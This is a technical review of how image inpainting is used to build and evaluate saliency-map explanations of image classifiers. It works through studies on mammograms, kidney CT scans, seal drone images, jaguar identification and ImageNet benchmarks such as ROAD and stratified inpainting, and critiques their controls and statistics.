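Two simple controls would make flips easier to interpret. One steers toward the same class in random regions of the same size, which Sobieski and colleagues came close to doing. The other fills the chosen region neutrally. If neutral fills also change the prediction, the original prediction depended on that region. If only steered fills change it, the flip depends on the content they add.

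### Few saliency maps use neutral diffusion fills

Very little published work uses neutral diffusion fills to make saliency maps. The most direct test is a comparison by Ademi and colleagues, who put a diffusion inpainter into LIME, but only on faces 64 pixels wide. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion on drone images. No study seems to have repeated the ImageNet comparisons of FIDO or LIME-G with a neutral diffusion model.

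The method closest to occlusion is TRIM, a security tool from *Beyond Small Patches* (2026). It looks for backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to associate with a particular label. TRIM uses Stable Diffusion with a generic prompt to replace one segment of the image at a time, and checks whether the prediction changes. Neutral fills should suit this task unusually well, because an inpainter can redraw a goose's head from its body, but the rest of the image gives no clue to an attacker's pattern once the pattern is fully hidden.

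Other recent projects are similar but differ in the model they explain or the fill they use. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) removes one named object or part at a time, such as a beak, and records the drop in the class score. This test is neutral, but the inpainter is LaMa, as it is in Lindl and colleagues' version of LIME. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to find the regions that matter for answering questions about images, but it steers the fills with prompts written to make the correct answer false.

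Some medical work falls between the two kinds of fill. *IBO* (2024) and *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) both use RePaint with a model trained only on healthy tissue. The training data bias the fill toward healthy tissue, because the model has never learned to generate a tumor, but no classifier or prompt guides it.

The computation required is probably the main reason for the gap. Sobieski and colleagues' version of RePaint needed 2,410 passes through the diffusion network per image, so a LIME explanation with 1,000 copies would take about 2.4 million passes. Averaging 64 fills of a single region, as in the goose example, would take about 154,000. A counterfactual needs only one fill, which RCSB makes in 100 passes.

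## Medical scans and wildlife images: use in the field

Inpainting has two advantages in medicine and ecology that it lacks on ImageNet. Specialists can judge whether a fill is plausible, and researchers can train an inpainter on exactly the content they want it to paint, such as healthy tissue. The published studies use the second advantage more than the first.

### Painting healthy tissue into a mammogram

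Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, explained a classifier that separates healthy mammograms from those with a mass. They used a deletion search, which looks for the smallest region that has to become healthy-looking tissue before the classifier calls the scan healthy. With p for the probability of "healthy" and ℓ for its log-odds, the search minimizes

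−log p(x') + [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x')] + 0.1·TV(z) + 0.1·S(1 − z)

The first two terms of the formula fall as the classifier rates the altered scan as healthier. TV is the total variation penalty on ragged masks, and S measures how much of the breast the filled area covers. The search starts from a regular grid of holes and takes 100 steps. The formula only makes sense if its class is the healthy one. The paper describes it as the diseased class, but the search would then preserve the mass.

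Major and colleagues preferred deletion because it avoids filling large areas that don't matter to the classifier, where an inpainter can add implausible anatomy. They decided against a GAN because earlier medical GANs had limited resolution and could produce out-of-distribution images. They wanted to fill each missing pixel based on nearby tissue while preserving the overall anatomy.

The inpainter uses partial convolutions, which ignore missing pixels. If only four of the nine pixels under a 3 × 3 filter are visible, the layer uses those four and divides the result by four. It then marks that position as known, so the hole shrinks from one layer to the next. The training loss combines pixel reconstruction with terms for overall appearance and smoothness, and has no adversarial term.

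They trained the inpainter on 2,000 healthy scans, cutting up to 400 small square holes into each, some scattered and some clustered. These holes resemble the ones a mask search produces, unlike the single rectangles used to train DeepFill. Since the training scans contained no masses, the inpainter should paint healthy tissue even where a perfect inpainter would continue the mass. That makes it more like the background painter in the goose example, whose score drops matched what the classifier used. But its fills are harder to predict where a mass is half covered, because it wasn't trained on such cases.

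The test set had 334 scans with masses and 778 healthy ones. The classifier's AUC (the chance that it scores a random scan with a mass above a random healthy one) was 0.89 on the original scans. Filling random holes in healthy scans lowered the AUC only to 0.88, while filling mass tissue lowered it to 0.83.

The first result is a useful control, which gray patches failed badly in the freight car photograph. The second is less impressive. If the classifier relied only on the masses and the fills erased them, the AUC would drop to about 0.5. The holes may have covered only parts of the masses, or the classifier may use something else that differs between the two groups of scans.

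When a healthy-looking fill lowers the mass score and similar fills elsewhere don't, the classifier has responded to something in that region that healthy tissue lacks. This could be the mass itself or something next to it that the same fill removed, such as a surgical clip.

### How close the masks came to the masses

Major and colleagues compared their masks with plain gradient saliency maps and CAM saliency maps, neither of which uses a fill. CAM builds its map from the classifier's late-layer activations. The table gives average distances in pixels on 576 × 448 scans. The Hausdorff distance is the farthest any point of one region lies from the other region.

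| Map | Share of the breast | Distance between centers | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting search | 2% | 137 | 227 |
| Inpainting search, no size or smoothness penalty | Not given | 163 | 328 |
| CAM, top 50% | 43% | 200 | 359 |
| CAM, top 25% | 24% | 182 | 309 |
| CAM, top 10% | 10% | 144 | 232 |
| Gradient, top 50% | 50% | 164 | 371 |
| Gradient, top 25% | 25% | 163 | 350 |
| Gradient, top 10% | 10% | 166 | 329 |

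The inpainting search gave by far the smallest masks and the shortest distances. But 137 pixels is almost a third of the scan's shorter side, so many of the masks must have been far from the mass.

The inpainting search's lead over CAM also depends on the threshold. CAM got closer to the masses each time the threshold rose, and at the top 10% it was only 7 pixels behind. A CAM map cut to 2% of the breast might have done as well. Without the size and smoothness penalties, the inpainting search was no better than the gradient map, so a realistic fill isn't enough by itself to locate the masses.

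In the examples shown, the masks follow the edge of the mass and leave out its center. Major and colleagues consider this reasonable because the edge distinguishes a mass from other tissue. But once a deletion search has masked enough to change the prediction, masking the center as well would only increase the size penalty. The classifier could therefore use the center too.

The study did not test any heuristic fill, on the grounds that blur and noise are unsuitable for medical images. Running the same search with blur would have shown whether that is true. The results show that the whole method beat CAM and the gradient map, but not that the inpainter was the reason.

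### Healthy reconstructions and removed tumors

A year earlier, Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, also defined deletion as replacement with healthy tissue. They trained a VAE on healthy images only, expecting it to reconstruct a diseased scan as a healthy one, and used the reconstruction as the fill. They tested it on retinal scans with macular degeneration and on brain MRI scans with lesions. They report that this fill worked better than other ways of altering the image, and that the results were more robust than those of methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the network's weights directly. One weakness of the design is that the VAE's input includes the lesion, so traces of it can remain in the reconstruction.

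*COIN* (Shvetsov, Ariva and colleagues, 2024) removes kidney tumors from CT scans for a different purpose, to outline the tumors without training on hand-drawn outlines. Its GAN takes a complete slice and generates changes to add to it. Training rewards changes that make a fixed classifier label the slice normal and penalizes unnecessary or ragged ones. The areas that change most become the tumor outline. Because the GAN doesn't fill a masked region and is trained to change the classifier's output, its edits are not a neutral fill.

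The data came from Tartu University Hospital in Estonia and included 291 tumor cases and 300 controls. Five radiologists drew the reference outlines, with at least two working on each scan. COIN's edits flipped the classifier's prediction for 98.0% of images. The average intersection over union with the radiologists' outlines was 0.432 for COIN, 0.352 for a reimplementation of an earlier counterfactual method, and about 0.29 for RISE and two CAM methods. On artificial blobs placed inside kidneys, COIN scored 0.646, the earlier method 0.445, and RISE 0.397.

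The comparison somewhat favors COIN because Shvetsov and colleagues cleaned up the outlines from the two counterfactual methods, keeping only the largest connected piece, but describe no such cleaning for the saliency maps.

A good outline is also weak evidence of what the classifier uses. When Shvetsov and colleagues removed the classifier's signal from the training loss, the overlap on the artificial blobs fell to 0.424, still slightly above RISE's score. The GAN could apparently find many of the blobs with little help from the classifier. An explanation should cover only what the classifier uses, which might be just the tumor's edge, so it need not match an outline of the whole tumor.

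### What physicians see after the lesion is gone

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) reports a blinded test of whether physicians still see disease in a region filled by LaMa, which none of the previous three studies does. The study is about models that answer questions about scans, but its findings about the fills apply to classifiers too. Two trainee physicians read 128 images without knowing which were edited. The images were split equally among originals with a lesion, images with the lesion filled, images with a fill of the same shape elsewhere, and lesion-free images.

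The physicians could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. But they reported a finding in 35 of 64 readings (55%) of images with the lesion filled in, well above the 10% limit Gurram had set in advance.

That limit was unrealistic for these readers, who also reported findings in 23 of 64 readings (36%) of the lesion-free images. The fair comparison is therefore 55% with 36%. The gap was widest for brain MRI, at 8 of 14 readings compared with 2 of 14. For colonoscopy, the counts were 3 of 12 and 2 of 12, so the fills seem to have worked there.

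Gurram suggests that signs outside the mask, such as swelling or displaced tissue, may explain the remaining findings, but the readers gave no reasons. If Gurram is right, a classifier that still reports disease after the fill may be using real evidence outside the mask.

In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience blindly rated 70 mammograms whose lesions had been replaced by diffusion fills and 30 real healthy ones on a five-point scale. The filled mammograms scored slightly lower, both for the realism of the whole image and for how healthy the marked tissue looked. But real mammograms often got only 2 or 3 for realism, partly because of the collection's low contrast and badly cropped breasts, so a fill can score close to them without being very convincing.

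Six radiologists then rated 100 filled mammograms, this time with no real ones mixed in, and found fills of larger lesions less realistic. The researchers made the fills as extra training data and did not test whether filling a mammogram changed a classifier's prediction. The ratings therefore support using such fills for small lesions but don't validate any explanation.

A plausible edit can also change medical content it was meant to preserve. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) used a generator to clean up 200 X-rays of children's hands. In one example the edit also made the bones look more mature, and predictions of age and sex got worse across the set. The researchers made three versions of each X-ray, and the predicted sex differed between versions for 29.5% of the children, so a result from a single fill can easily be specific to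 that fill.

### Removing seals from drone images

The wildlife study, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used one fill per edit. It explained an object detector, which draws a box around each harbor seal it finds in a drone image and gives the box a confidence score. The researchers trained the detector on 1,897 images from Glacier Bay and counted any box scoring at least 0.40 as a detection.

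Of the 76 test images, 44 had a detection. A segmentation model turned the detection boxes into outlines of the seals, and Stable Diffusion filled the outlines with natural background. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion after looking at the output of four inpainters. LaMa, which Lindl and colleagues used successfully in LIME, often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills in this study.

After the seals were filled in, the detector found nothing in 36 of the 44 images (82%). The paper gives a mean confidence of 0.108 for the other 8, but this can't be their average because every remaining detection scored at least 0.40.

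The appendix's formula for the drop in confidence sets scores below 0.40 to zero and averages over all 44 images. If the 0.108 was calculated the same way, the scores add up to 44 × 0.108 = 4.75, or about 0.59 for each of the 8 images. The reported standard deviation of 0.239 also fits 36 zeros and 8 scores around 0.59. The average before the edit was 0.696, so the remaining detections were nearly as confident as ordinary ones, and much more confident than 0.108 suggests.

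Some of these detections may come from flaws in the fill. Others may be seals that scored below 0.40 at first and so were never masked. The researchers noticed that removing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in another.

The edit removes the seal's shape, texture and color together, so it shows only that the detector usually needs a seal. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the detector relies on the seal's shape and structure. The edit is a sensible check before using a detector in the field, but it shows little about how the detector works.

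### Boats and new backgrounds

The researchers also used Stable Diffusion to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a convincing boat, and the detector still labeled 10 of those as seals. The researchers took this as a sign that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals.

The failed attempts make this less certain. The detector stopped reporting a seal in 26 of the 44 images. It still reported one in 10 of the 20 images with a convincing boat (50%) and in 8 of the 24 with neither the original seal nor a boat (33%). With so few images, the difference could be chance. Stable Diffusion also had to fit each boat into a seal-shaped hole, which may have given the boats the outline of a seal.

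In the reverse test, the researchers cut out the seals and pasted them onto 15 generated backgrounds, including a desert, an office and a city. The model detected no seals in only 42 of the 660 combinations (6.4%). This miss rate was 31.8% for beaches and 18.2% for rocky ground, where the background sometimes hid parts of the animals.

This is fairly good evidence that the detector doesn't need ice or water to find a seal. But the 6.4% failure rate may be too low, because an image counted as a failure only if the detector found nothing anywhere in it. On several backgrounds, such as clouds and a photo studio, the detector labeled other objects as seals, so an image could pass even if it had missed the real seal.

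Experts compared the original and edited images side by side and judged whether the edits were ecologically plausible. The paper describes what the edits showed but gives no ratings, so readers can't tell how often the experts accepted a fill or whether they agreed with each other.

### Masks that come from the detector

The seal masks started from the detector's boxes, so the test excluded any seal the detector missed and the 32 images with no detection. If the detector had boxed a dark rock, filling in the rock would have counted as removing a seal. False detections were rare on the test set, where precision was 0.94, so this probably affected few images, but it would matter much more with a weaker detector.

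Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* by getting their masks from a separate segmentation model prompted with "jaguar". They studied models that recognize individual jaguars, which people can tell apart by their coat patterns. Blacking out the animal would leave a jaguar-shaped hole that reveals its pose, so they filled the hole with background from FLUX.1-Fill, a generative inpainter.

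The test used 371 photographs. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues scored how well each model matched photographs of the same jaguar when given only the filled background, then divided this by its score when given only the jaguar. Across 16 models, the ratio ranged from 0.52 to 1.17. A ratio above 1 means that the model identified the jaguar better from the background than from its coat.

A model trained on wildlife had a ratio of 0.52, while another with the same architecture had a ratio of 1.03. Traces of the jaguar in the fills could raise all the ratios, but both models were given the same fills, so the difference between their ratios is more reliable than either ratio alone.

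### The same region with a simpler fill

Few of these studies repeat the same test with a heuristic fill. For seals, the closest comparison is *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025), by the same team and with images from the same bay. Covering the most important superpixels with a plain mask ended the detections in 97% of images, compared with 80% for noise and 21% for blur.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 82% for Stable Diffusion, because Zhou and colleagues used a different detector and chose the regions differently. They also acknowledge that masks and noise may disrupt a detector for reasons unrelated to the missing seal. Filling the 44 sets of seal outlines with gray, noise and blur would have allowed a proper comparison with very little extra work.

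Gurram's study compares fills on the same masked regions. On 125 medical images, Google's Gemini 4 Argon still reported 32.8% of the lesions after LaMa filled them in, but only 8.8% after Telea's algorithm, a heuristic fill, did. According to Gurram, the model treated the smooth Telea patches as signs of editing. The simpler fill therefore made the model seem much better at detecting that the lesion was gone.

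Gurram also fills regions of the same shape elsewhere in the image, which helps detect this problem. If a fill away from the lesion also changes the classifier's output, the edit itself is affecting the output. The seal study has no such control, although repainting a seal-shaped patch of ice would have been easy.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares fills for the starting image that methods such as integrated gradients use to represent missing information. The fills include standard choices, such as all zeros, and healthy versions of the scan. The researchers also tried to score the resulting maps by replacing the most important pixels and measuring the drop in the classifier's confidence. To check this test, they applied it to a reference map with no importance outside the annotated region. They concluded that the test wasn't meaningful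 for their scans, where replacing pixels easily distorts the subtle patterns that the classifier detects.

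## Inpainted images as a test of other explanations

Researchers also use inpainters to evaluate saliency maps produced by other methods. Tests such as the deletion metric must fill the pixels they remove, and Agarwal and Nguyen used gray. A different fill can rank the same maps differently, so a method's benchmark ranking depends partly on the fill.

### How much the ranking depends on the fill

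Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five fills: the mean color of the dataset, pieces of random training photographs, colors drawn from the image itself, Telea's algorithm, and RePaint's diffusion inpainting. They first measured how well a classifier still works with each fill, using the R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope) score, which doesn't involve a saliency map. They filled superpixels in random order, recorded the probability of the class the classifier originally predicted, and took the area under the resulting curve. A high score means the classifier still recognizes the original class from what remains of the image.

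Diffusion scored highest on both ResNet-50 classifiers. Pieces of other photographs made the probability fall steeply because, although they were real image content, they didn't fit the rest of the picture. Mean color did badly on one ResNet-50 but much better on the other, which had a more elaborate training recipe and had apparently learned to ignore flat patches. People therefore can't tell by looking at a filled image whether it will confuse a particular classifier.

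The choice of fill typically changed the score by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels. Smaller superpixels made the two inpainting methods more reliable, since small holes are easier to fill convincingly, but made the plain fills less reliable.

As with FID, an inpainter that restored every hidden object would score best. One of the paper's results suggests that restoring objects is not the main reason for diffusion's lead. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches and can skip some of them, so they need no fill. Skipping patches gave nearly the same R-OMS score as filling them by diffusion, and the transformer's internal activations were similar. If the diffusion model had often restored features the transformer needed, the filled images should have scored clearly higher.

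Blücher and colleagues then graded saliency maps in 40 setups, combining the five fills with two classifiers and four superpixel counts from 25 to 5,000. In each setup they ranked six methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels once with the most important first, as in the deletion metric, and once with the least important first, where the probability stays high longer if the map is good.

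The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings in the first order and 23 in the second. The table shows results for three common methods with two of the fills. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time.

| Fill and removal order | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs, most important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |
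| Training photographs, least important first | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion, most important first | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion, least important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |

Changing either the fill or the order moves integrated gradients from first place to last, or from last to first. Someone could therefore make a method look good or bad just by choosing the setup.

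### A grade that depends less on the fill

Much of this disagreement arises because the tests differ in how far a good map can improve on a random order. Suppose a fill disrupts the classifier so badly that removing pixels in random order gives an area of 0.15. A perfect map can then improve on that by at most 0.15 when the most important pixels are removed first, but by up to 0.85 when they are removed last. With a more reliable fill and a random-order area of 0.6, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4.

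In the experiments, the spread between methods correlated with the R-OMS score at 0.88 when the most important pixels were removed first and at −0.92 when the least important were removed first. A realistic fill therefore makes the first test more informative and the second less. With the least reliable fills, random maps even outranked established methods in both orders.

Blücher and colleagues' remedy is to combine the two orders into one score, the symmetric relevance gain:

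SRG = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

A random map has a combined score of zero on average with any fill, and the maximum is always 1. Using the combined score reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighboring methods near the bottom. Scores also varied less across the 40 setups. For LRP, the variance was 0.011 in one order and 0.013 in the other, compared with 0.0005 for the combined score.

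A benchmark that uses the combined score doesn't need slow diffusion fills, and the paper's final comparison uses Telea's algorithm. But consistent rankings can still be wrong. The subtraction removes an effect that raises or lowers both curves equally, such as a general loss of confidence whenever gray appears. It doesn't remove a disturbance that occurs only when the fill covers a particular edge, so a map that marks that edge still scores higher because of the disturbance.

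### Repainting with the second-choice class

Under the usual tests, any fall in the original class counts in a map's favor, even if the classifier now sees a fountain or a jigsaw puzzle. Cohen and colleagues accept only one outcome, a change to the class that the classifier originally ranked second. Their test, called stratified inpainting, works as follows:

1. It averages the saliency map over patches of 16 × 16 pixels, or 196 patches for a standard image.
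2. It hides the top 10% of patches and has Stable Diffusion repaint them, using the name of the second-choice class as the prompt.
3. If the prediction changes to that class, the map earns up to one point. Otherwise it earns nothing.
4. It repeats this with the top 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

A weight sets how much of the point the original map receives. The same explanation method makes a new map of the repainted image for the second-choice class. The weight is the share of the new map's top pixels that lie in the repainted area or were already among the top pixels for that class in the original image. If three quarters do, the original map scores 0.75.

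This is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change, but its weakness is that the confirmation comes from the method being tested. A method that marked the center of every photograph, whatever the classifier did, would always get the full weight, while one that drew a new random map each time would automatically lose much of it. Two independent random selections of 30% together cover 51% of an image, so a random map would lose about half of each point at that step.

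This affects the paper's main numerical result, which concerns how well each test separates real methods from random maps. Cohen and colleagues rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the average method and the random map:

| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
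| Mean color | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stratified inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Inpainting separated them best on the three convolutional networks and came just behind blur on the transformer. The weighting probably accounts for some of this, since the methods bunched closer together without it. Random maps also produce scattered holes, which Stable Diffusion fills poorly even after the grouping into patches. A compact region in the wrong place would be a harder comparison than random maps. Sobieski and colleagues changed most predictions between similar classes by repainting compact random shapes, though they used a different generator and steered it with the classifier.

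SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, ranked first on the convolutional networks under all three older tests. Under stratified inpainting, the top method was instead Grad-CAM or FullGrad, which combines gradients from all of the network's layers. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from its scattered maps, because many small holes disrupt a classifier wherever they fall. That is plausible, but the same scatter puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage with Stable Diffusion, so the new ranking could instead reflect the inpainter's weakness.

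Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, offer some evidence in SmoothGrad's favor. They kept a blur fill but estimated how much of the accuracy loss came from the blur itself. To do this, they applied each map's mask to an unrelated photograph, where the mask carries no information about importance. The estimated artifacts were too small to change the ranking, and SmoothGrad still came first of four gradient methods with 20% of the pixels blurred. But they didn't test Grad-CAM or FullGrad.

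Cohen and colleagues also ran a user study in which 22 people gave 656 answers. They chose images on which stratified inpainting and an older test favored different methods, and asked which method's map better fitted the picture and its label. People strongly preferred the map that inpainting favored, and they mostly agreed (Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

This result supports only the plausibility of the maps, although the paper presents it as support for their faithfulness to the classifier as well. The participants had no way of knowing what the classifier used. If a network recognizes a tench by the fishing net, for example, most people would still prefer a map that highlights the fish.

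Stable Diffusion also has to be able to paint the requested class. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 pictures of each ImageNet class and kept the classes for which the classifier recognized at least half the pictures. This left 661 of the 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG and 704 for the transformer. Stable Diffusion paints fine-grained classes especially poorly, so the benchmark probably underrepresents cases where small details matter most. The 50% limit on repainting also doesn't prevent Stable Diffusion from adding a small new object.

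### Tumor slides and animal parts

*IBO* (inpainting-based occlusion) evaluates seven CAM-related explanation methods on lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. The test divides each explanation map into five bands of importance and replaces the image regions in the top four, one band after another, with healthy tissue generated by a diffusion model. Each method's score is the area under the resulting curve of tumor probability, where lower is better.

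The paper's reference ranking orders the seven methods by how well their maps overlap expert-drawn tumor outlines. Ranking the methods with inpainting put five of them (71%) in the same position as the reference ranking. The best of five heuristic fills matched the reference for three, which the paper rounds to 42%.

This advantage is weaker than it looks. In the reference, Full-Grad is clearly first with an overlap of 0.690, and Eigen-CAM is clearly last with 0.426. The other five methods lie between 0.644 and 0.648, differences too small to mean much on 100 test samples. All six fills put Full-Grad first and Eigen-CAM last, so inpainting leads only because its order for the middle five is closer to the reference. A random ordering of those five would match the reference at least as well as inpainting does about 9% of the time. Overlap with a tumor is also a doubtful reference, as it was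 for COIN.

The inpainted slides were much closer to the originals than the blurred or blacked-out ones. On LPIPS, which uses a network's internal features to measure how different two images look, inpainting scored 0.038 after the first band, compared with 0.070 for blur and 0.111 for black. After all four bands, the scores were 0.218, 0.390 and 0.557. A low LPIPS score doesn't show whether the filled region looks like natural tissue or still contains tumor.

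Badisa and Channappayya apply the part-removal test from FunnyBirds to real photographs. Their method, Inpainting the Gaps, uses ImageNet photographs in which people have outlined parts such as heads and legs. The inpainter MI-GAN paints background over these parts, in up to 32 combinations per photograph. The test then compares rankings of the parts as FunnyBirds does.

The test covered eight versions of explanation methods on four vision transformers. On the standard one, ViT-Base, seven of the eight had rank correlations between 0.39 and 0.42, so the test barely distinguished them. It separated them better on a transformer trained with the DINO method, where the best, Generic Attribution, reached 0.73.

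The paper reports that Beyond Intuition is superior when the test masks pixels but loses this advantage with inpainting. The paper's scores only partly support this. They include both removal orders, so one can calculate Blücher and colleagues' combined score from them, given here in percentage points of accuracy. The better version of Beyond Intuition still leads on two of the four transformers, ViT-Base (4.6) and ViT-MAE (6.0), while Generic Attribution leads on the other two (7.8 and 3.4). The paper gives no scores for masking, so the effect of the fill on the ranking is hard to judge.

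Inpainting the parts instead of masking them helped preserve ViT-Base's confidence but made little difference to the DINO and MAE transformers. Badisa and Channappayya attribute the small effect on DINO and MAE to their training on partial views and isolated patches, which makes a realistic fill less necessary.

### Grading a map with its own fill

Tests of LIME-style methods in 2026 found that maps usually score best when tested with the same fill used to make them. If an inpainter leaves a smear whenever it covers a fence, and the smear lowers the classifier's score, the map will mark the fence as important. A test with the same inpainter will reproduce the smear and make the mistaken map look correct.

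Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage with Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates. They made the maps with four fills and graded each map with all four. The table shows how many points of symmetric relevance gain each map fell short of the map made with the grading fill.

| Fill used to make the map | Graded with mean color | Graded with training photographs | Graded with image colors | Graded with Telea |
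|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean color | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training photographs | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Image colors | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Telea | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The matching map scored highest in every case but one, and that exception was tiny. Its advantage ranged from almost nothing to 0.07, which is large for this benchmark. With Telea as the grading fill, LRP scored 0.35, the best Shapley map 0.47, and the Shapley map made with mean color 0.40. Using mean color instead of the best fill therefore reduced the Shapley map's lead over LRP from 0.12 to 0.05.

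Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley maps beat every other method, but their other final benchmark is less reassuring. It used diffusion as the grading fill and removed the most important superpixels first. None of the maps it compared were made with diffusion, because computing Shapley values with it would require too many filled images. LRP scored 0.21, between Shapley maps made with training photographs (0.22) and those made with mean color (0.20). The Shapley maps no longer had a clear lead, though the change in removal order may also have contributed.

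These tests therefore don't use a generative inpainter both to make the maps and to grade them. Chang and colleagues' pixel-removal test for FIDO did, using DeepFill for both. The advantage could well be larger there, because FIDO searches for a mask that works well with DeepFill's fills and can exploit their errors, while a Shapley value only averages over such errors. Stratified inpainting, *IBO* and Inpainting the Gaps avoid the problem because none of the methods they grade uses an inpainter. They would no longer be neutral if they graded a map made with the same generator they use. The simplest protection is to grade with a fill that none of the maps used, or with several fills.

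### A deliberately simple fill

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues argue that a fill mainly needs to hide where pixels were removed. Suppose a model has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good saliency map marks the object's pixels, but removing those pixels leaves a gray hole on the same side, so the model can still get the answer from the hole's position.

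The danger is greatest in benchmarks that retrain the classifier on the filled images, because the new classifier can learn to predict the class from the shape of the holes. Rong and colleagues tested this by training a network on only the black-and-white masks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks that revealed the most about the class, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

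Their benchmark, ROAD (Remove and Debias), therefore uses a fill that blends in but adds no content. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors:

pixel = ⅙·(sum of the 4 direct neighbors) + ¹⁄₁₂·(sum of the 4 diagonal neighbors)

When neighboring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another, so the computer solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the fill by its smoothness.

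ROAD also skips the retraining. With the linear fill, rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the removal order. With a fixed color, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. Grading one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

Rong and colleagues also tried a GAN. It hid the holes best, but it sometimes added features that were not in the original image, such as new markings on a dog, and produced artifacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. The table shows how well the rankings from the two removal orders agreed on CIFAR-10 and Food-101, a set of larger photographs. A correlation of 1 means full agreement.

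| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed color | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

The linear fill does very well on CIFAR-10. On Food-101 without retraining, which is how ROAD is meant to work, it does worse than a fixed color. The paper calls this a slight decrease and notes that the methods' curves are often close together there, so small differences can change the ranking. The evidence for the linear fill still comes mostly from very small images.

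Blücher and colleagues' later analysis offers a less damaging explanation for the GAN's negative correlations. When the least important pixels are removed first, a fill that keeps the classifier confident makes methods score similarly, so their ranking may be largely noise. If so, poor agreement between the two removal orders is a reason to distrust that test, but not necessarily the GAN.

### A classifier that has seen the gaps

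Another solution is to change the classifier. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) divides each image into 16 patches and continues training an ImageNet classifier on photographs, half of which have one random patch set to zero. Images with a blank patch are then no longer out-of-distribution, so the fill doesn't have to be realistic. The blank patch can't reveal the class either, because its position is random.

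To grade a map, the test blanks each patch in turn, records the drop in the class score, and computes the rank correlation between these drops and the map's total in each patch. The choice of fill hardly changes the ranking of methods. The ranking with blank patches correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and at 0.96 with the ranking for blur, after training with each fill.

The extra training takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and changes the model only a little. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its probability for the correct class moved by an average of 0.049, compared with a difference of 0.133 between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a VGG network. Still, the test evaluates explanations of the retrained classifier, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain a classifier already in use.

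The same test without the extra training gave a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that unfamiliar images distort a benchmark much less when only one patch is missing than when most of the picture is removed. But CAM-based methods ranked highest without the training, while a version of integrated gradients that starts from random noise ranked highest with it. Adding SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with. SmoothGrad also did poorly in Cohen and colleagues' test, but a different method came first there, although both tests were designed to solve the out-of-distribution problem.

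All the scores were low for an ordinary ResNet-50. Among the methods that work with any network, the best had a correlation of only 0.25. A network called BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small patches and so almost contains its own saliency map, reached 0.80.

But training on gaps doesn't solve the problem of the goose's head. A classifier trained on incomplete pictures learns to recognize a goose from whatever is left, so it makes up for the missing part internally, as an inpainter does with pixels. With the most damaging patch blank, the extra training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%. Part of that gain probably comes from ignoring the blank square, and part from making better use of the other 15 patches.
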